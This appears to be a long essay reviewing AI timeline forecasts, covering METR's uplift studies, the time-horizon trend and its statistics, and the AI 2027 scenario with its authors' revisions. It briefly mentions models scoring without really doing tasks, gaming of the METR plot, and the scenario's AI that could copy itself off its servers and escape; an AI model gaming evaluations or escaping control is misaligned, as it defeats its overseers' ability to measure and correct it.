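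In a hypothetical case, a new feature takes ten working days: four to write the code, two to review it, and four to decide what to build, test it with customers and release it. AI makes writing the code four times as fast, which saves three days. Reviewers now have more code to read from everyone, so review takes three days instead of two. The feature is ready in eight days, so the company delivers features only 1.25 times as fast. The gain in value is smaller still if the company uses the saved time to build features that customers want less than the earlier ones.

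Some code is also never released. METR's *Notas de investigación*, an index of its research notes, summarizes a March 2026 test in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The coding benchmarks behind many forecasts count such changes as successes.

### What developers' own impressions are worth

Companies often ask their staff how much AI helps, which is cheap and can cover any kind of work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. The speed figure may be higher because people count, for instance, the days it would have taken to build a dashboard by hand, even if they would never have built one without AI. Value is more relevant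 to forecasts of AI progress, though it is harder to judge.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when AI was slowing down developers in METR's trial. The trial involved different people doing different work, so it does not prove the respondents wrong. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two of them had published their work, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

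Nobody knows how much to correct these self-reports. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. Someone who claims to be 3 times as fast is claiming to need 33 percent of the time. With the same error, the true figure would be 73 percent, or a speedup of 1.4. But that error comes from 16 people using tools now well over a year old. Self-reports are better evidence of a trend if the question stays the same. METR's respondents answered 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, although they gave both answers on the same day.

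The uplift reported from inside AI companies has risen faster. A post shared by the forum user wunan gives a median uplift of 2-fold for Anthropic's heaviest AI users in November 2025, from a survey that METR says had fewer than 20 respondents. Kwa reports a median of 4-fold for Anthropic's staff in March 2026, well above his estimate for a later quarter. The same doubts apply to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff have since reported and to OpenAI's survey of its researchers.

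METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids both self-reports and the refusals that spoiled the second trial. The pilot randomly assigned every participant either Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or its newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making it 1.8 times as fast.

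That is a large gain from replacing one model with another released within the same year. It comes on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already added, which the pilot cannot measure because everyone used AI. The task also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can time the script after every change and no reviewer or customer has to approve the result.

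## The lengthening of tasks AI can finish

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete without a person's help at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and many short-timeline forecasts since then have reached their dates by extending that trend.

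### From tasks to a number

METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each scored by a program. It hires professionals with about five years' experience, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and times them. They earn $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for finishing fastest, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one, two and four hours make it a two-hour task. METR has no valid timings for 29 percent of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead, as Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

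METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next steps. Each AI attempts every task six times, and staff look for runs in which it got a passing score without really doing the task. METR then fits a logistic curve, in which the probability of success p falls as the task length t grows:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds fall each time the length doubles. METR chooses the values that best fit the recorded successes and failures. The odds are even when the right side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β).

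Two points determine a logistic curve of success probability against the logarithm of task length. METR's August 2025 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, were 137 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. The base-2 logarithms of these lengths are 7.098 and 4.644. At 80 percent the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The slope β is therefore 1.386 / (7.098 − 4.644), or 0.565, and the intercept α is 0.565 × 7.098, or 4.01. The curve gives GPT-5 a 66 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 26 percent chance on an eight-hour task.

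GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long GPT-5 works before failing. When AI finishes a task, it is usually several times faster than a person. GPT-5's even odds of success at that length are an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR says its two-hour tasks would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, but someone who already knew the code would need less time.

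### Three versions of the trend

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In the first version, which used 170 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in early 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) extended the line and forecast that in under five years AI would be doing software tasks that take people days or weeks.

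In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimated time horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, so the recent trend became steeper.

| Period | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (using the first version's estimates for the oldest models) |
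| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR thinks the new tasks cover a slightly different range of difficulty, so the choice of tasks explains some of the gap between the columns. It does not explain why growth within each column is faster in recent years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, because results can be checked automatically.

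On 20 November 2026, METR published a third version, which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, close to the earlier estimates for the period since 2024. The faster pace has therefore continued, with little sign of a further speed-up.

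### Why the old tasks ran out

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time. By February 2026 METR had few such tasks left. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

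GPT-5's curve helps show why the interval was so wide. A model with the same β would have a 50 percent horizon of about 13 hours if it succeeded on 60 percent of eight-hour tasks, and about 23 hours if it succeeded on 70 percent. With 19 tasks, the difference between those two success rates is about two tasks.

The lengths of those tasks were also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest and estimated the rest. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

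On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Beyond that, the tasks could show that a model was very capable, but could not distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one with any confidence.

Having few tasks in the relevant range also makes a score easier to manipulate. *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks fell in the range that decided the leading scores at the time. A company could train its model on similar machine learning and cybersecurity problems, and solving one or two more tasks would noticeably lengthen the model's horizon. Adding tasks reduces this problem. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the first set of tasks, and 2.3 times with the larger set in Time Horizon 1.1. But METR's *February 2026 progress report*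 (2026) already concluded that METR would have to build much longer tasks.

### From a trend to a date

AI would reach a time horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, in mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in mid-2030 if it doubles every seven months. Both dates are counted from May 2026, when METR set 16 hours as the limit of its old tasks. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings, which is about two years at the faster rate and four at the slower one.

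Nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to automate a programmer's job. The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and includes Jurkovic's threshold of six weeks and Lifland's of ten years.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six working weeks (240 hours) | 2.6 | Late summer 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | Summer 2028 | Early 2030 |
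| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | Summer 2029 | Early 2032 |

These dates are for a 50 percent success rate, and an employer would usually want a higher one. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was about five and a half times as long as its 80 percent horizon, a gap of nearly two and a half doublings. If newer models have a similar gap, requiring 80 percent success delays each date by about nine months at the faster pace and 17 months at the slower one.

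Cotra gives a reason the threshold might be low. Several people cannot usefully share the job of fixing one failing test, but they can divide a month-long project, and they almost always divide a year-long one. If long projects were just collections of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably finished 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some copies planning and assigning the work and others doing it. The measured horizon would then rise sharply. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

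The curve could also steepen because better AI speeds up AI research, an effect the AI Futures Model includes. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The measurements do not yet show that doubling times are shrinking continuously. METR found in March 2025 that steady exponential growth fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Doubling times have become shorter since then, but a single speed-up around 2024 would also explain that. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning around that time, and if they cannot keep expanding it as quickly, growth may return to the older rate.

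### Forecasts made from the trend

Progress was faster than the original trend predicted. Doubling every seven months would have taken the leading horizon from 56 minutes in March 2025 to about seven hours in November 2026. The reported horizon, a work week, is almost six times that. METR had forecast that AI would finish tasks of "days or weeks" by 2030, and AI reached the lower end of that range in less than two years.

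For most of 2025, people who expected a sudden acceleration forecast less accurately than those who extrapolated the trend. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August of that year, but it was just over two. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. A commenter replying to tdo made a similar point against AI 2027, whose accelerating curve reached a horizon of four hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2025. By that measure, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, and the record the following April was 1.5 hours. But Opus 4.6 probably passed eight hours at 50 percent success in February 2026, six months after the date Greenblatt had considered.

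Cotra made the most precise of these forecasts. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the leading 50 percent horizon at the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. She had set the median a few hours above what the growth rate since 2019 implied, in case the faster recent pace was the true one. After Opus 4.6 came out in February, she wrote on 5 March that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She raised her guess to over 100 hours, if a horizon that long could be measured.

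A 40-hour horizon with a few weeks of the year left would be at about the 80th percentile of her forecast. But GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so a model released on trend at the end of December would have a horizon of roughly 80 hours. That would make her January median more than three times too low and her March guess slightly too high. The leading horizon in January was about five hours, and doubling it every 3.6 months for a year gives 50 hours, so she had extended the trend too slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did the same with the 80 percent horizon.

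### Statistical objections

METR's formula assumes that doubling the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, replacing the formula's straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where the tasks were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their two models predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a standard logistic curve did, on all twelve scores they used.

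The correction mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a range the best models passed long ago. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's horizons.

Their finding is more of a problem for extrapolation, because there is no particular reason why going from one month to two should be as hard for AI as going from one hour to two. If difficulty barely rises with task length beyond 40 hours, as Cotra's argument about dividing up projects implies, the dates in the table would move earlier, and if it rises steeply, they would move later. Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. No measure of AI capability has equal steps as degrees Celsius do, so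 exponential growth in a measure need not be exponential growth in ability. This is correct, but a forecaster doesn't need equal steps if the trend stays regular and the threshold is meaningful.

The human times are uncertain too, although METR's calculation treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace.

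The doubling time is more robust because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every human time were twice too long, correcting the error would halve every horizon without changing the growth rate. But an error that varies with the length or difficulty of the task would not cancel out. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who finish sooner than a typical professional. Recent horizons would then be too short compared with older ones, and true growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

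The method also leaves unclear why AI succeeds less often on longer tasks. A model may have some risk of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work, or longer tasks may more often include something it cannot do at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time-horizon curves alone cannot reveal how the risk of failure changes during a task, and that researchers need repeated runs of the same task to find out. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of such runs, 83 percent of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if attempts were independent. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in particular tasks rather than in chance errors that accumulate over time.

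### Real work and judgement

METR's tasks are also much tidier than most jobs. METR rates each task on 16 kinds of messiness, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives an average score of 3.2, with no task above 8. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR itself rejects that reading, saying that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs and that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizons, and in some fields the measure may not work at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite research by Mertens and colleagues, who found that the time a task takes people was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically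 useful tasks.

Records of AI use inside companies point to much shorter horizons than METR's trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own work with an extrapolation of that trend. The extrapolation gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI's work and 9 minutes for Google's.

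The extrapolation Naam chose accounts for some of this gap. If the ratio between its two horizons matched GPT-5's, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50 percent success would have a horizon of about 7 hours at 80 percent, still about 36 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also responds to the objection that employees sometimes assign impossible tasks. Even a modest share of such tasks would matter a lot, because if a fifth of tasks were impossible at every length, no AI could exceed 80 percent success at any length.

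A constant 36-fold gap is a little over five doublings, so it would delay the dates by about 19 months at the current pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, which is a more serious problem for short timelines. Four months is a short period, but if this continues, the gap between real work and the benchmark will widen each year.

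METR's November update tested judgement directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The test designs are improving, however, as METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. The bar is presumably set lower than usefulness to METR, since the staff found no design useful.

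Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining UC Berkeley who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding will take much more work. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for tasks that are hard to verify. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from grades such as "borderline", because they have no unit like hours. The dates in the table are therefore for work that a computer can check, and anyone forecasting fully automated research has to guess how much later AI will match researchers' judgement.

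## AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

The forecast behind *AI 2027* is the best-known one to use METR's time-horizon trend. Readers took the scenario seriously partly because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written an earlier one that held up well. "What 2026 Looks Like", posted in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out, described AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. Several of its predictions came true roughly on time: companies turned language models into chatbots that were fun but shallow, spent more than $100 million on training a single model, and got better results by having models work in several steps, and AI assistants were in wide use by 2026.

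Other parts of the story were wrong. Kokotajlo expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in October 2022. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was playing at a strong human level by November 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories, which has not happened. When he wrote the story, his median date for AGI was 2029. In the AI Futures Project's post about its December 2025 model, he recalled writing the story almost entirely from intuition. The story's record is impressive, but it is only one story, and people remember it because it did well.

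### From agents to superintelligence

In an interview with Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the group wrote the scenario because it knew of no good ones that tried to follow events all the way through. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the field. In mid-2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable. Late that year, OpenBrain finishes Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research and also good at hacking, because the same training teaches both skills. Coding automation grows quickly in early 2026, and by the end of the year AI makes research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast.

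In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to other computers and survive there if it escaped. The superhuman coder arrives in March, a superhuman AI researcher follows within months, and superintelligence exists by about the end of the year. The story has two endings, one in which the race with China continues and AI kills everyone, and another in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. By the time the scenario was published, its authors' median forecasts were later than these dates. One of them explained in a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that it had been too late to rewrite the story.

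### Two ways to date a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the date in two ways. The first extended the time-horizon trend. They started from 15 minutes, the task length at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80 percent of the time, and assumed this length was doubling every 4.5 months in March 2025. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that growth would stay exponential, a 45 percent chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before, and a 10 percent chance that each would take 10 percent more.

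If the doubling time starts at T and shrinks by a fraction s with each doubling, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / s

Going from 15 minutes to Lifland's threshold of ten working years takes about 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, they would take about six years, until spring 2031. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, they would take 37 months, until spring 2028. The model also added a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and it sped up progress as AI took over more of the research. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. His median from this method was August 2027, and the most likely year was 2026, which is now almost over.

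The other method began with RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to estimate when AI would match the score of the best human working for eight hours, and got 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives medians in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

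| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning the company's own specialized work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

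The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. These sums only approximate the median totals, and AI's help with research would shorten the wait. The largest disagreement is about working without tests or clear instructions. The FutureSearch forecasters doubted that AI would soon plan as well as people do when feedback is hard to get. They pointed out that a real project can involve dozens of people with different and changing goals, which an AI would have to remember and trade off. They also thought that an AI might have to understand a million lines of code to make the necessary changes, and that training data for such work could be hard to produce.

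After considering factors outside the models, Lifland gave a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder, and Kokotajlo and Jurkovic gave 2028. The three FutureSearch forecasters together gave 2033. A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) summarized their reasons for the later date as research bottlenecks, commercial incentives at AI companies and government intervention. The last reason fits poorly with the forecast's assumption of no government slowdown, so part of the gap between FutureSearch and the others may be due to forecasting under different conditions.

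### titotal's criticism

In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, published a long criticism of the model, especially its faster-than-exponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon at the end of 2028 whatever horizon it starts from, even 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it passes a trillion years before then. Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed the shrinkage at 10 percent, with no range of uncertainty and little argument for that figure.

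titotal also fitted two different curves to METR's eleven data points, and both fitted about equally well. One went to infinity before 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months by then. Running the model backwards revealed another problem. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66 percent faster than in 2022 because of AI's help, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI was speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent.

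The main cause was a programming error. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant to interpolate only the part of the speedup above 1. With a speedup of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. A widely shared chart of the forecast also showed a curve that the model had not generated.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* accepts that the error made the forecasters' median nine months too early. They paid titotal $500. Correcting it, along with errors found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and by the forecasters themselves, moved Lifland's trend-method median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. The response agrees that many curves fit the data, but argues that a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

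They also defended the faster-than-exponential curve. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They added that long projects depend heavily on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes. An AI that can manage a thousand-year project probably has most of the skills for a two-thousand-year one, so the later doublings should be easier. Lifland now thinks he should have given this kind of growth a probability above 45 percent.

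These arguments make it plausible that the curve eventually bends upwards, but the forecast depends on when and how sharply it bends, and there is not yet enough data to tell. By November 2026, shrinking doubling times alone would have given an 80 percent horizon of about 12 hours, and constant doubling times about 5.4 hours. The latest models' estimated horizon of about 7 hours is closer to the constant-doubling figure, but not by enough to rule out shrinking doubling times.

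### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single three-stage model, whose first stage ends with the automated coder. In this model the time horizon depends on effective compute instead of the date, so it grows more slowly if growth in chips or research staff slows, and faster if AI helps with research. The automated coder arrives when the horizon reaches a threshold the forecaster chooses.

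The second stage runs from there to a superhuman AI researcher and depends mainly on research taste. Automated coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but they still share a limited supply of chips, so the choice of experiments matters more. The model therefore needs estimates of how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes automated and how quickly it improves after that.

In the third stage, AI has replaced the human researchers and improves itself. New ideas get harder to find while AI gets better at finding them, and progress accelerates if the second effect is stronger. In the new model's median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last. In the version behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the last. Doublings still get faster in 38 percent of the new model's simulations,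 and a growing supply of chips can keep progress going in the others.

With Lifland's median inputs, the old trend method had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder if growth was faster than exponential, and September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model gave December 2031, three to five years later. Most of the delay came from fixing the model, and little from new evidence about AI. About two years of the five-year difference came from expecting less help from AI before it can do all the coding. The old model had left out how research gets harder as easy improvements run out, and had overestimated how useful partly capable AIs would be. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the chips needed for experiments added another. Changes to other inputs accounted for the remaining year, including about seven months because the measured 80 percent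 horizon had grown more slowly than expected.

The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the forecast date for the automated coder was 2034 under exponential growth, five years later than under his preferred curve. With the faster doubling time seen since 2024, exponential growth gave a date of 2030.

### From time horizons to uplift and revenue

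In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. They shortened their estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, based on METR's new task set and the latest models. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for the automated coder from a three-year horizon to a one-year horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower threshold removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace, which was a substantial part of his revision.

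By August the group wanted an alternative to time horizons, since it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Lifland and colleagues preferred to use coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives software engineers at AI companies, and extrapolated its excess over 1. If U is today's uplift, A is the uplift at which coding is fully automated, and the excess doubles every D months, the wait is

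D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's values were U = 2, A = 20 and D = 5. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters.

| Inputs | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | May 2028 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Threshold of 32 | September 2028 |

The 1.04 is roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible, based on METR's second trial, and the 32 is the full model's median threshold. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to adjust for an unusually capable new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt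 thought the growth was slower.

If employees always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, the measured doubling time is still right, but the estimate of today's uplift is too high and the forecast date is too early. Uplift has a clearer threshold than the time horizon does, but its current value is much less certain.

The group's third method uses the leading AI company's annualized revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The group extended that relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers, so they gave this method less weight than uplift.

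All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be, because he chose the inputs to all three and they share the same projections of computing power. The full model gave an earlier date than the simple formula because it lets the doubling time shrink as coding nears complete automation. He settled on a median of November 2027.

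### Grading the scenario

The scenario can also be checked without any of these models. The 65 percent pace that Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 came from 15 numerical predictions for 2025. Seven of these were about computing power, so the authors averaged over categories to keep that subject from dominating. Among the results were these:

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
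| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench score started at 72 percent, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. Computing power was mostly on schedule, though probably nobody had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's. The speedup of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the scenario's start. The 80 percent time horizon was slightly ahead of a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but it was at only 66 percent of the pace shown in the incorrectly drawn chart.

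In August Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the increase may be due to their dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one they missed on SWE-bench. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown in the survey they used. Leaving out that prediction, which has little to do with how fast AI improves, would have raised the estimate further. China had not merged its AI projects, as it does in the scenario, and American companies' security was worse than OpenBrain's.

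The story's less measurable parts have held up fairly well. FutureSearch points to Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic said this ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, much as Agent-1's does in the story. It initially limited access to about 40 organizations. But such similarities are easy to find afterwards in a long story, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it cannot measure how many details were right.

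Of the scenario's predictions for the end of 2026, revenue is close to schedule, but the 80 percent time horizon, the measurement on which the authors first based their date, is well behind. The scenario has the leading company earning $55 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July, so the larger of the two was earning at least $50 billion. In a typical model run at the scenario's pace, the time horizon reached about three working weeks by the end of the year, nearly nine doublings from the starting point. The measured horizon of seven hours is only about five doublings from that point.

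### Moving in both directions

The next table shows how the two main authors' median forecasts changed. AGI here means top-expert-dominating AI. The April 2026 dates for AGI are approximate because the authors reported only a shift of about a year and a half.

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
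| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August, forecast January 2029 for the automated coder. In April 2026, FutureSearch moved its median for the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. The 2032 figure was its original model result, which it had adjusted to 2033. The automated coder does not have to be as fast or cheap as the superhuman coder, so it should come somewhat earlier. Allowing for that difference, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts in August 2026 were about the same as in April 2025. Another revision followed in November,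 after evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

The reversals alone are not a bad sign, since the direction of a good forecaster's next revision should be hard to predict. Lifland's earlier record is more worrying. According to the AI Futures Project, his AGI median was 2060 in 2021, then moved to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. Each revision was earlier than the last, which suggests he kept revising too little. His later revisions were also small compared with his uncertainty, since his first 80 percent interval for the superhuman coder ran from 2026 to after 2050.

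The reasons for each revision are more informative than its direction. The April 2026 revision was mostly a sound response to new measurements showing faster growth. The December 2025 change to the model mostly corrected mistakes, which is a sign of a weak model. Lifland's judgement was better than his models' calculations, because he had expected such mistakes and so set his own median at 2030 when the models gave 2027 and 2028.

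Kokotajlo's judgement may have been better than the model too. In December 2025 he felt that the automated coder was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model and moved his dates later. He also wrote that he would probably move them earlier again within a few months because of private information. A forecaster who expects to move his dates earlier should do so immediately, so waiting was a mistake however good the model was.

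The authors' forecasts also moved with those of the rest of the field. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) describes how short timelines spread in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and how opinion swung back later that year. Either shared evidence or a shared mood could explain this. A good model should at least help people with the same evidence to agree, but the authors' model has done little of that. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80 percent interval for the automated coder ended in April 2030, while Lifland's ended in October 2070.

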